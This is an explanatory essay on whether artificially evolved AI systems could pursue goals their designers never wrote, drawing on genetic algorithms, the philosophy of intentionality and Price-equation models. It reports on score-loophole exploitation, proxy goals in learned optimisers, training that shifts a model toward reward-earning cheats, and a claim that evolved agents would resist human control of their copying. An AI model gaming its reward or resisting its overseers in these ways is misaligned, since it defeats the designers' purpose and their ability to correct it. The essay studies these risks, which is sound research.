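# Whether an artificially evolved AI could acquire goals its designers never wrote down

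## How artificial evolution works and what would count as an unwritten goal

Artificial evolution is a family of computer methods based on natural selection. A program starts with a population of candidates, such as robot controllers, neural networks or trading strategies. It keeps and copies the ones that do best, makes random changes to the copies, and repeats the cycle, sometimes for tens of thousands of generations. Engineers use these methods to find designs they could not work out by hand, and biologists use them to study evolution in experiments they can rerun.

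Designers set up the process of artificial evolution and usually write the rule that decides which candidates get copied, but they don't write the final candidates themselves. An evolved system might therefore pursue something that appears nowhere in what its designers wrote. Judging whether this could happen requires understanding how the process works and defining "pursue" strictly enough to test.

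### How an evolutionary algorithm runs

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, evolution needs only replication, variation and competition, none of which depends on DNA. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how a computer provides all three by copying a data structure, randomly altering parts of the copy, and applying a rule to select which structures survive.

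The most familiar form of artificial evolution is the genetic algorithm, which *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) breaks into steps. The programmer first chooses an encoding, a way for a string of symbols (the genotype) to represent a candidate with traits and behaviour (the phenotype). The string might list the connection strengths of a neural network or the instructions of a short program. The computer then fills an initial population with random strings, so that the search starts from many different places. It scores every candidate with the fitness function, the written rule for what counts as doing well. It selects parents, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and recombines pairs by swapping portions of their strings. It then mutates a few symbols in the offspring and repeats the process from the scoring step with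 the new generation.

A standard practice problem is to evolve strings of binary digits, here six digits long, using a fitness function that counts the ones. In roulette-wheel selection, each string's chance of being chosen is its share of the total score.

| Generation | String | Score | Slice of the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 010010 | 2 | 20% |
| 1 | B: 110100 | 3 | 30% |
| 1 | C: 001000 | 1 | 10% |
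| 1 | D: 011011 | 4 | 40% |
| 2 | E: 011100 | 3 | 23% |
| 2 | F: 111011 | 5 | 38% |
| 2 | G: 011010 | 3 | 23% |
| 2 | H: 010001 | 2 | 15% |

Suppose the wheel picks D twice and A and B once each, so C leaves no offspring. D and B swap everything after their third digit, which gives 011100 and 110011. D and A swap everything after their fourth, which gives 011010 and 010011. Mutation then flips two digits at random, regardless of the effect on the score. One flip turns 110011 into 111011, the best string so far, and the other turns 010011 into 010001, which is worse. The average score has still risen from 2.5 to 3.25, and flipping the fourth digit of 111011 would give the maximum score of six.

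Real runs use bigger populations and often refine the procedure. Some programs select candidates through small tournaments instead of spinning a wheel, and some copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that it isn't lost by chance.

In the counting problem, the string is the whole candidate, and the fitness function fixes what a perfect one looks like. When designers evolve a controller, by contrast, they write the encoding, the score, the simulated world with its physics and objects, and settings such as the mutation rate, but not the wiring that earns the score. Many different wirings may earn it equally well. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) demonstrates this with fifty separate populations of simulated creatures, evolved in a world where blocks fell from above. The score counted how many small blocks a creature caught and how many large ones it avoided.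 Each creature had a network of at most eight elements: two sensors, two motors and four in between. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 runs had reached a perfect score. Six of those 13 had evolved networks with feedback loops, while the other seven passed signals in one direction only.

The description "it tries to catch small blocks" fits everything the creatures with perfect scores do, but it restates the rule the experimenter wrote. We can't tell from a perfect score whether the description also fits anything inside the creature.

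### Selection without a written score

Lehman and colleagues compare a fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. An engineer who wants a walking robot might score each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls, then breed from the highest scorers. The score reflects what the engineer wants, or at least what they thought to measure.

Other systems have no written score. They rely on implicit selection, in which digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and those that survive and copy themselves persist. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes one such system, *Tierra*, in which the biologist Thomas Ray placed one self-copying program in a block of blank computer memory. Its copies filled the space, the operating system cleared out older programs to make room, and occasional copying errors produced variants. Faster-copying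 programs evolved. Short parasites that could reproduce only with the help of longer host programs also evolved, although nobody had written a rule that rewarded parasitism. Hosts that resisted the parasites then appeared.

Ray thought this freedom essential, writing that organisms are "not free to invent their own fitness functions" when a programmer fixes selection in advance. Taylor is more cautious, because a designer who writes no fitness function still specifies much of the system. Tierra's programming language let one program search for and run a neighbour's code, which made parasitism possible, but it ruled out many other ways for organisms to affect each other. In *Polyworld*, where simulated animals with evolved neural networks eat, fight and mate, the designer supplied the short list of actions. *Avida*, a descendant of Tierra, falls between the two kinds of selection because its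 programs copy themselves but reproduce faster if they solve computational problems that the experimenter has chosen. The absence of a fitness function is therefore poor evidence that an outcome is unwritten, so one has to examine the initial conditions too.

### Fitness, reward and goal

People often run together what selection favours, what an agent's learning responds to, and what the agent pursues. These can come apart.

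The process that copies candidates uses fitness, which usually sums up a whole trial or lifetime and may be inaccessible to the candidate. Reward is used by an agent that learns while it runs. In reinforcement learning, actions followed by reward become more likely, and the reward function is the signal that training is meant to increase. An AI engineer normally supplies that signal by hand, whereas evolution supplies it in animals, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out. Many evolved systems, including the block-catchers, do not learn during their lives and have no reward function. For systems that have one, *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the reward as aligned with evolution when maximising it also maximises fitness. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) found that the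 best reward for a given fitness function may bear no direct relationship to it.

Many systems do not pursue any goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching itself. A neural network, however, might come to run its own search, comparing possible plans and picking the ones that rate highest by some internal criterion. Programmers do not specify that criterion directly. Training or selection finds one that worked in the conditions at hand.

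Their toy case is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk competently to a red object instead of a door. Redness was a proxy, a feature that accompanied success in the original mazes but not in the new one.

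The same split occurs in biology. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day, and experiments with artificial light show that they track light intensity. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports that selection probably favoured this movement for a benefit that varies with light, such as safety from predators. If the plankton have a goal, it is a level of brightness, even though brightness itself did not benefit their ancestors.

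### A forager and its lamps

An unwritten goal is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake and that neither the fitness function nor the initial conditions specify as something to seek. For example, the designers may write a lamp into the world without writing an instruction to approach lamps.

Imagine simulated foragers selected for how much food they eat. The program adds a point each time a forager's mouth closes on a pellet, and the pellets grow under lamps. After many generations, the designers find high scorers and want to know what they have bred.

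One forager has found a single pellet, which it picks up and drops several hundred times. This is loophole exploitation, which satisfies the fitness function as written but defeats the designers' purpose. If the forager pursues anything, it pursues pickups, the event that the designers wrote the program to count.

Another forager heads for the lamps because they lead to pellets. Light is an instrumental goal for it, meaning that it pursues light as a means to something else. Nobody wrote "go to the light" here either, so an aim's absence from the code proves little. This forager's light-seeking depends on food, which is in the score.

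A different forager pursues light. It also heads for the lamps and eats well, since the food is there, but eating is incidental. This forager has an unwritten goal. As long as pellets grow only under lamps, its record may be indistinguishable from that of the forager that pursues food.

### Telling them apart

The obvious experiment is to break the link between the outcome and fitness, for example by leaving the lamps on but growing the food in the dark. A forager that sought light as a means of finding food should stop seeking it, provided it can learn and has had time to notice the change.

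Psychologists run a similar test on animals. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before a later session, the researchers let them fill up on that flavour or another one, then counted how often they pressed the lever when pressing earned nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the drink they had worked for, which suggests that they had been pressing to get it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes another procedure, in which animals act less once they are given the reward whether or not they act.

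The animal researchers, however, call an action habitual rather than goal-directed when it continues after its outcome has lost its value. A forager that keeps visiting lamps in a world where lamps yield no food may want light, or it may be repeating an old routine. One that cannot learn will keep visiting them because it cannot register the change. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *The evaluation of devaluation*, that goal-directed actions look like habits if an experiment does not devalue the outcome enough. Similarly, if a few pellets were left under the lamps, a forager that visits them only for food could appear to want light for its own sake.

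Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to move step by step through small mazes drawn as text. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. In mazes with two equally good paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The fall from 100% to 17% fits with the key being mostly a means. The remaining pick-ups could reflect a weak pull towards keys or plain distraction, and counting them doesn't distinguish between the two.

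Blocking the usual route helps to tell a goal from a routine. If a wall blocks the familiar path to the lamps, a forager with a fixed routine will walk into it, while one that pursues light should go around, push a box aside, or take a route that none of its ancestors took. The philosopher Ernest Nagel named two signs of goal-directedness: persistence, which is getting back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is reaching the goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure persistence as how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by comparing the length of its path with that of a perfectly direct path as the starting distance grows. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following heat, and they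 treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with no cut-off score.

Finding a new way around an obstacle is better evidence of a goal than returning to course after a push. An old objection to behavioural tests is that a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom from wherever it is pushed, but the ball will settle behind a ridge placed in its way.

Even better evidence would be a part of the system that evaluates outcomes. Ideally, researchers would find something in the forager that rates places by brightness, alter it to rate them by some other property, and see the forager's choices change to match. They would need to make the alteration because, as Albantakis points out, a network does not necessarily use the information that an observer can extract from it. Arghal and colleagues, for example, could decode a rough map of the maze and several planned moves from their model's internal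 activity, but this alone does not show that the model used them. Failing to find an evaluator would prove less than finding one, since nobody knows whether a system needs internal search to have coherent objectives, as Hubinger and colleagues concede.

Some philosophers doubt that any set of tests can do this. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness is not objectively measurable, because one can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse in a maze might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. The forager raises the same problem. Lamps give off warmth as well as light, so nobody can tell which one it pursues without testing it on a cold lamp or a warm dark plate. Rajcic and Søgaard add that in a maze with no cheese, random wandering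 is as consistent as any other behaviour with the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese, so a fair test has to keep the outcome within reach.

These points limit how precisely anyone can name an evolved system's goal, but they are less of a problem for a cruder comparison between possible goals. If a forager repeatedly passes up food to reach the lamps by routes it has never used before, "it pursues food" describes it badly, even if "it pursues light" needs refining.

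The original question now divides into three. The first is whether selection can produce an unwritten goal. One well-tested case would show that it can. The second is how often this happens, which can only be measured by counting complete sets of runs, including those with unremarkable results. Collected anecdotes can't supply that count, since Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions because they were surprising. The third is whether designers can prevent it with a better score, a more varied world or closer inspection of what they are about to copy. Answering that requires comparing designs, and the answer may well differ from one kind of goal to another.

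## Philosophical arguments about whose goals an evolved system has

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating whenever the room gets colder, but most people would say that the goal of a warm room belongs to the householder. An evolved program is a harder case because people wrote the score that determined which of its ancestors were copied, so its goals might indirectly be theirs, yet nobody chose its internal structure. Philosophers were arguing about whose goals a machine has well before anyone evolved a sophisticated one, and their answers affect what can count as a goal the designers never wrote down.

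### Dennett's robot

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about or directed at something, as a belief is about the weather or a desire is for chocolate. Many hold that artefacts have only derived intentionality, which comes from people. On this view, a chess program has the goal of winning only in the sense that its programmers wanted a program that wins, while people have original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else.

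Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, attacks this view with a thought experiment. Someone wants to see the 25th century and can get there only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for four centuries. A fixed installation could supply both, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway through it, so the sleeper has the capsule put inside a giant robot. Since the sleeper can't give orders, the robot must find fuel, spot danger and make its own plans. It may have to compete with other people's robots or form alliances with them. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which will take a century and some of which will be mistakes. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission, and it might then act against the sleeper's interests or destroy itself.

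If artefacts can have only derived goals, then this robot's goals are derived, however sophisticated it is. Dennett argues that people are in the same position. He uses the biologist Richard Dawkins's picture of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't plan or react quickly, and natural selection produced brains that can. So anyone who says the robot's goals are merely derived because of their origin has to say the same about human goals. Dennett accepts this. He thinks human goals are both real and derived, and that only natural selection has a claim to original intentionality, though it represents nothing and has no foresight.

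Dennett acknowledges that engineers designed the robot on purpose, while nobody designed people. He answers that selection can favour a heart because it pumps blood and not because of the sound it makes, so we can ask what a heart is for even though no one designed it. An evolved controller falls somewhere between the robot and the heart, since a person wrote the rule for scoring it but not its wiring.

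In Dennett's story, the robot gets its goals from the sleeper but can still end up working against the sleeper. Calling a goal "derived" describes where it came from and doesn't limit what it can be. Dennett makes the same point about people, whose interests as they see them may diverge from those of their genes. A machine could therefore get all its goals from its makers and still pursue something they never wrote down. The story shows only that this is coherent, not how often selection produces it.

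### The case for original goals

Dennett names John Searle, Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke as his opponents, and shows where they disagree with the example of a drinks machine that accepts US quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where it also accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size, weight and metal. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States but correct in Panama, where accepting a US quarter is now the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what its "accept" state means must depend on what people use it for.

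Everyone in the dispute agrees that what the drinks machine's states mean depends on how people interpret or use it. Dennett's opponents deny that this is true of people. They say that when a man looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse, there is a fact about what he is thinking that doesn't depend on how anybody interprets or uses him. Kripke puts this intuition most plainly when he asks whether he doesn't know directly that he means "plus" by the word "plus".

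This intuition is hard to give up, but it doesn't help much with an evolved machine because it rests on each person's introspection. Dennett's robot could probably talk fluently about its own aims, but someone who thinks artefacts have only derived goals would attribute that to its programming.

Dretske offered learning as a criterion that one could apply from outside. The states that engineers install in a machine have whatever functions the engineers assign, but a machine that learns from its own encounters with the world might acquire states with functions of their own. In a letter to Dennett he wrote that "we could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", although the artifact couldn't have it when first created. Fodor objected that this account requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong,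 and that any such line is arbitrary.

Dennett's own objection, which applies directly to artificial evolution, is that if trial and error during one lifetime can give a state a function of its own, then trial and error over many generations ought to do the same for inborn wiring. Dretske resisted this by denying that there are any innate beliefs or concepts, which would mean that no evolved controller has beliefs or concepts unless it learns. But he needs a reason why the timescale matters, and neither Fodor nor Dennett thought he had found one.

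### Purposes fixed by selection history

Several philosophers have tried to say what a thing is for by looking at its past. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a rough definition under which a thing can have a function in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and exist because they did it. It can also get its function from something else that has that job and produced it as a way of getting the job done. Hearts get their function in the first way, and the definition also covers tools. An advantage of the definition is that a thing keeps its function even when it can't perform it, so a broken can opener is still for opening cans.

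The philosopher David Papineau applies a similar idea to desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he holds that a desire is for whatever effect led selection, or an individual's learning, to favour that desire.

The copying route applies well to a genetic algorithm. The simulated foragers from the previous section have their wiring because earlier copies of it earned points by closing a mouth on a pellet, so doing that is the wiring's function, even if the designers never imagined such wiring. The designers' wishes matter under the production route, because they ran the program to get creatures that feed well. The two routes usually give the same answer, but they differ on the forager that picks up and drops one pellet several hundred times. It is working perfectly according to its copying history, but it is defective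 given what the designers wanted.

Millikan can accept both verdicts. According to *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, lecture notes on a later book of hers, she holds that people have many purposes that can conflict. Exploiting a loophole would then be a conflict between two inherited purposes, one from the score and one from the people who wrote it.

The forager that pursues light for its own sake is a harder case, and the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a very similar creature. His kimu are colour-blind animals, but a mutation gives some of them an internal state that responds to red. These mutants enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers are out of reach. Pietroski says the kimu want to see red. If someone planted a red flag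 among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it.

On Millikan's theory, however, the state represents the absence of snorf, because that explains why the state spread, and she accepts this result. By the same reasoning, the light-loving forager's attraction to lamps is about food, even if it ignores food whenever food and light are in different places. If this is right, selection can hardly give a system an unwritten goal directly, because the scored outcome that explains why the goal spread also determines what the goal is. But this conclusion follows from a definition, so no experiment could confirm or refute it.

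Other accounts based on selection history reach different conclusions about the kimu. Karen Neander held that a sensory state represents what selection shaped it to respond to. The kimu's eyes respond to red and cannot detect safety, so on her account they represent red, and the forager's sensors would represent brightness. Part of the problem is that selection favours whole chains of effects. The encyclopedia gives the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let them climb to higher ground, reach richer pasture and leave more offspring. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all these effects. The forager's chain runs from light to pellets to points to copies, and its selection history alone doesn't determine which link is the goal. Papineau and others have proposed rules for choosing, while Dennett thinks that in such cases there may be no fact about which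 link is correct.

*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* suggests a way to keep Millikan's account without its odd conclusion about the kimu. It argues that the machinery behind an intention can have an evolutionary purpose, while the intention itself is purposeful in a more immediate sense that doesn't reduce to the evolutionary one. The forager would then seek light, even though its wiring is for feeding. This view allows an evolved system to have goals its designers never wrote down, and it fits the way biologists separate how a behaviour works from why it evolved.

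Accounts based on history also have a well-known awkward consequence. If a cosmic accident assembled an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would not be for pumping blood on Millikan's definition, because it has no history of selection. She compares it to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. Millikan points out that nothing as complex as a person has ever appeared by accident. Simple doubles, however, can easily arise in a computer. There are only 64 strings of six binary digits, so the random first generation of one run may well contain the string that another run took many generations to reach. On a historical account, only the evolved string would have a purpose, even though both strings would do the same thing.

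In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) accepts that a system's history matters, but says that it has a goal only if its actions affect what it faces later and it has learned by crediting earlier actions for the rewards they made possible. He compares AlexNet, a network trained to label photographs, with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score. Training gave AlexNet a function, but its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. DQN meets the condition because its moves change the situations it faces later, and its training credits the earlier moves that led to a reward.

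On Butlin's account, an evolved controller that never learns has functions but no goals, while one that learns from reward has the goal of getting more reward. If evolution supplied the reward function, that goal need not match the score the designers wrote. So Butlin's account, unlike the strict reading of Millikan's, allows an evolved system to have a goal its designers never wrote down, but only if the system learns.

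### Albantakis's two brains

Albantakis thinks that a system's history and behaviour are the wrong basis for deciding whose goals it has. Her evidence is the block-catching experiment from the previous section, in which about half of the perfect scorers had evolved feedback loops. She compares a perfect scorer whose signals run one way, from sensors to motors, with one in which two inner elements feed back into each other, and asks whether the goal of catching small blocks could mean anything to either network itself.

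She first considers measuring how much information a network's internal state holds about the blocks, beyond what its sensors detect at that moment. It seems to hold very little. In a similar task, a larger network with ten inner elements reached only about 0.6 bits, less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In any case, she argues, this measures a correlation that interests the experimenter, who chose in advance which features of the world to look for.

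Albantakis uses integrated information theory, a framework from consciousness research. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), is roughly the information a system loses when one cuts it in two where the cut does least damage. In a one-way network, at least one part is unaffected by the rest, so Φ is zero. In the other network, two elements feed back into each other. They have a Φ above zero and form a small unit with a boundary that leaves out the sensors and motors. Albantakis concludes that the networks are equally fit, but only the one with feedback contains anything that a goal could belong to. She doesn't say that this unit has a goal. It has at most three working mechanisms, and she thinks creatures like these are "still a long way" from having goals of their own.

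The argument depends on the theory, which is hard to test because, as Albantakis concedes, a one-way network with enough elements and enough time could in principle solve any task. For any looped network that performs a task, there could therefore be a one-way network that performs it equally well with a Φ of zero. Success at a task thus can't show that Φ has anything to do with owning a goal. The connection rests instead on the theory's starting assumptions about what makes something a single entity, and a person who doesn't share them has no reason to treat a loop between two logic gates as the beginning of a self.

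Her experiments do support a more modest claim about evolution. The populations evolved more integrated networks when the task required more memory (catching blocks of sizes 3 and 6 but avoiding sizes 4 and 5). Networks with loops need fewer parts, so selection tends to favour loops when parts are limited and the problem is hard.

### Reproduction as the only goal of one's own

Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, ties autonomous goals to reproduction. He distinguishes an organism's true fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction, from the organism's own internal estimate of it. The lower the estimate, the more the organism randomly varies its behaviour or structure. Most of these changes make things worse, but a rare success can multiply quickly enough to make up for the failures. In his simulations, lineages with such an estimate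 did better than lineages without one.

He argues that an organism's ultimate goal is to raise this internal estimate of its fitness, and that its other goals serve that one. The estimate can be wrong, because it may leave out things that matter and include things that don't. On this theory, the light-loving forager is trying to raise its own estimate of its fitness, which gives too much weight to light.

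Van Hateren says that an agent's goals remain "parasitic on human goals" if people choose them. In evolutionary robotics, for example, an experimenter may breed from whichever robots move fastest. A self-reproducing agent, by contrast, would treat speed as a means and drop it whenever something else led to more copies of itself. Van Hateren also considers an agent that reproduces and evolves but has an assigned goal, such as speed, in place of the fitness estimate. Unless something isolates that goal from change, he expects it to drift towards reproduction, "gradually, but inevitably", and faster in more intelligent agents. He leaves open whether agents could acquire autonomous goals in some other way.

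The claim that only reproduction makes a goal autonomous depends on his theory of how internal states come to be about anything. His simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not that it is the only source of goals. The mechanism is also difficult to check in a real animal, because he says that the estimate is spread throughout the organism rather than held in a particular physiological variable.

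Whether goals drift depends on who controls the copying. If agents copy themselves freely, variants that put reproduction first should spread, but if people decide which agents to copy, the variants they choose spread instead. Van Hateren acknowledges this when he mentions animal husbandry, but he doubts that such control would last over agents capable of symbolic reasoning, which he expects would resist it.

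Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, similarly divides AI systems into designed and evolved ones. A designed system has an explicit utility function, a formula its makers wrote to rate outcomes, while an evolved system has an implicit one, which he says always amounts to persistence. He predicts that a designed system of superhuman intelligence will eventually rewrite its formula and stop doing anything, whereas an evolved one will put its own persistence above everything else. He calls artificial evolution "a less clear situation" because its programs persist by solving problems people set.

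Menezes illustrates the first prediction with a sliding-tile puzzle. The program gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one for each move, so a two-move solution earns 98. He then adds an action that replaces the scoring formula with one that returns infinity for any arrangement of tiles. The search picks that action and leaves the puzzle unsolved.

But this happens in his example only because he rates the rewrite by the new formula. Under the original formula, a one-step rewrite that leaves the tiles in disorder is worth minus one, while solving the puzzle is worth 98. A program that evaluated its options by its current formula would solve the puzzle. So whether a designed system goes inert depends on how it evaluates changes to itself.

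The prediction about evolved systems conflates what selection favours with what an individual pursues. Menezes himself says that persistence applies to the species, not to the organism as such, and that hunger, loneliness, boredom and lust, among other things, guide individual people. None of these is a desire to persist. Selection removes lineages whose goals stop them from lasting, but many different goals are compatible with lasting. For example, a lineage whose members love light can last as long as food grows under lamps.

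### Which disputes change a prediction

If the light-seeking forager, which can't learn, moves to a world where food grows in the dark, it will go to a lamp and starve. Dennett, Fodor and Millikan could all have predicted this from its wiring, but they would disagree about how to describe it. Millikan would say the forager was mistaken about where the food was. On Neander's account, its sensors registered the brightness correctly. Fodor might say it never had a goal of its own. Nobody disputes where the kimu would walk in the red flag case either.

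Albantakis's claim about ownership belongs with these disputes over the word "goal", since her two brains score equally well. Butlin's example of a network trained to copy everything a reward-trained agent does belongs with them too. He says that the copy is not an agent, because its training never took the consequences of its actions into account, but by assumption it behaves identically to the original. In practice the difference in training could matter, because a copy trained on a limited set of examples might behave differently from the original in situations the examples didn't cover.

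Other claims in these arguments are predictions. Van Hateren's theory implies that reproduction will replace an assigned goal in agents that copy themselves freely and can alter the goal, and researchers can look for that in simulated worlds. Menezes's theory implies that a designed system will stop working once it can rewrite its own formula. Dretske and Butlin's emphasis on learning also matters in practice, because a forager that learns may leave the lamp before starving.

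Naming an evolved system's goal after its selection history can mislead a designer who wants to predict what the system will do. "It pursues food" is a reasonable summary of why the light-loving forager's ancestors were copied, but a designer who relies on it will predict the wrong behavior once the food moves away from the light. Selection history is still useful for listing possible goals to test, because the system could have come to pursue anything that regularly accompanied a high score, as light did.

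## Mathematical models of what selection puts inside an agent

Light became a plausible goal for the foragers because it correlated with a high score. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, gives exactly how much selection changes a trait that correlates with success. It applies to any measurable trait, such as leg length or the strength of a forager's attraction to lamps.

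### The Price equation

Let z be the trait, and let w be an individual's relative fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves divided by the population's average. Then, from one generation to the next:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. It is zero when the trait has no association with fitness or when all individuals have the same amount of it. E(w Δz) accounts for imperfect copying. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its copies, and E(w Δz) averages this difference over all parents, weighted by how many copies each leaves.

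Suppose four foragers differ in how strongly lamps attract them, and the computer copies them according to how many pellets they eat. Two of them also turn left whenever they hit a wall, which doesn't affect how many pellets they eat.

| Forager | Pull towards light | Turns left at walls | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No | 0 |
| B | 3 | No | 1 |
| C | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| D | 6 | Yes | 2 |

The average pull towards light starts at 3. The average number of copies is 1, so each forager's relative fitness equals its number of copies. Multiplying each forager's pull by its number of copies and averaging gives 4.5, so the covariance is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. If mutation weakens the pull by one point in B's copy and in one of D's, the copying term is −0.5. The new generation's average pull is then 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4, an increase even though the scoring rule counted only pellets.

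The share of left-turners also rose, from half to three quarters, although turning left did not help any forager get pellets. The habit spread because the foragers that had it happened to be good at eating. This chance link will disappear once the program recombines parents and separates the two traits. But the link between light and pellets is part of the simulated world, so attraction to light will keep spreading as long as food grows under lamps and foragers differ in how much lamps attract them.

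The Price equation is true by definition. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives it by subtracting a trait's old average from its new one and rearranging. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) calls its various forms "simply notational descriptions for change". The equation therefore can't predict which traits will correlate with fitness in the future, but it does show that a designer can't restrict selection to the traits included in the score.

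Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single network in whatever direction improves its score. Frank shows that this fits the same equation. He splits the covariance term into the slope of fitness with respect to each trait and a matrix recording how the traits vary together. As a population narrows to a single point, the slopes become the gradient that engineers compute. In the forager population, left-turning rose along with the pull towards light because of the covariances in this matrix. Plain gradient descent has no such matrix, so it would not change a setting that has no effect on the score. *PRICE-RL*, a learning algorithm for designing biological sequences, uses the correspondence by splitting each update into a selection part and a copying part.

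### Goals that score the same

The trait in the Price equation can also be a goal. Let z be 1 for a forager that pursues light and 0 for one that pursues food, and suppose both kinds are equally competent. As long as food pellets grow only under lamps, the two kinds behave alike and leave the same number of copies. The covariance between goal and fitness is therefore zero, and it stays zero in every later generation under the same lamps.

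In a population of 1,000 foragers, say, 200 pursue food, 100 pursue light and 700 wander, and those with a goal leave twice as many copies as the wanderers. Selection will eliminate the wanderers, but on average there will still be two food-seekers for every light-seeker. Eventually only one of the two kinds will remain, because their ratio drifts at random in a finite population. If mutation never turns one kind into the other, the light-seekers have a one in three chance of being the survivors. A designer who examined only the scores would see the same steady improvement either way.

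More varied environments would help only if the two goals led to different behaviour in at least one of them. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which selection can't distinguish between two goals. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards the lamp being lit. One agent wants to press the button and another wants light, so both press it as often as they can. The reward arrives ten seconds after the press, which shows that it comes from the lamp. But a process that selects agents by their behaviour can't use this evidence, because both agents behave the same way.

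The training method determines what happens to such a tie. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from an AI alignment research group, models a system trained by reinforcement learning that starts with both an aligned motive and a misaligned one. The two succeed equally often in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. The more common motive is practised more and so reinforced more, which increases its lead, whereas under simple selection the ratio between the two would stay the same. Three runs with different starting mixtures looked identical throughout training, but afterwards only the system in which the aligned motive had started ahead behaved well.

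The starting mixture matters less when the scores differ. In another of Geodesic's models, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks while a cheat earns full reward every time. If the starting mixture favours honest work, the system can learn that first, but enough further training shifts it to the cheat. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

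Selection can also favour one of two equally scoring goals through the copying term, if mutation damages the wiring behind the other more often. Harris, whose main subject is AI systems that design their successors, reviews a model from biology in which fitness is a hill and mutation scatters offspring around their parents. With two heritable traits, his formula implies that a population on a hill grows at half the rate of the summit when the variance of mutation is half that of the hill. If the hill's variance is ten times as large and mutation is unchanged, the population grows at 80% of the summit's rate. A population on a broad hill with a summit of 7 therefore outgrows one on a narrow hill with a summit of 10, by 5.6 to 5. By the same logic, selection should favour whichever of two equally scoring goals is harder to break, whether or not it is the one the designers wanted.

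### When a built-in taste beats valuing fitness

So far, the unwritten goal has only done as well as the written one, but it can also do better. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people care about food for its own sake, when they could care only about having offspring and treat food as a means to that.

Rayo and Robson's answer depends on who has which information. Some facts, such as the value of fatty food, hold steady for many generations, so trial and error can shape inherited tastes to fit them. Rayo and Robson call this information s. Other facts, such as where the prey is today, are local, and only a living individual can observe them. This information is called t. In the model, evolution is a designer who sees s and gives the individual a utility function to maximise. The individual then sees t and picks the action with the highest expected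 utility. The individual can't see s, and the designer can't communicate it.

Two other arrangements would work perfectly if they were available. If the individual knew s as well as t, the designer could make it value only fitness. If the designer could write a separate instruction for every possible t, it could build an automaton that never had to work anything out. Rayo and Robson consider both unrealistic for humans. For example, nobody is born knowing that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children, but people seem to like the smell of mates with compatible immune systems, and this preference guides their choice in place of the knowledge.

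If neither arrangement is available, valuing fitness alone is "generically" not the best utility function, meaning that it could be best only by coincidence. This is because an individual that values only fitness and sees only t will make the same choice whatever s is. But the best choice rises with s, so a choice that ignores s can be right for at most one value of s.

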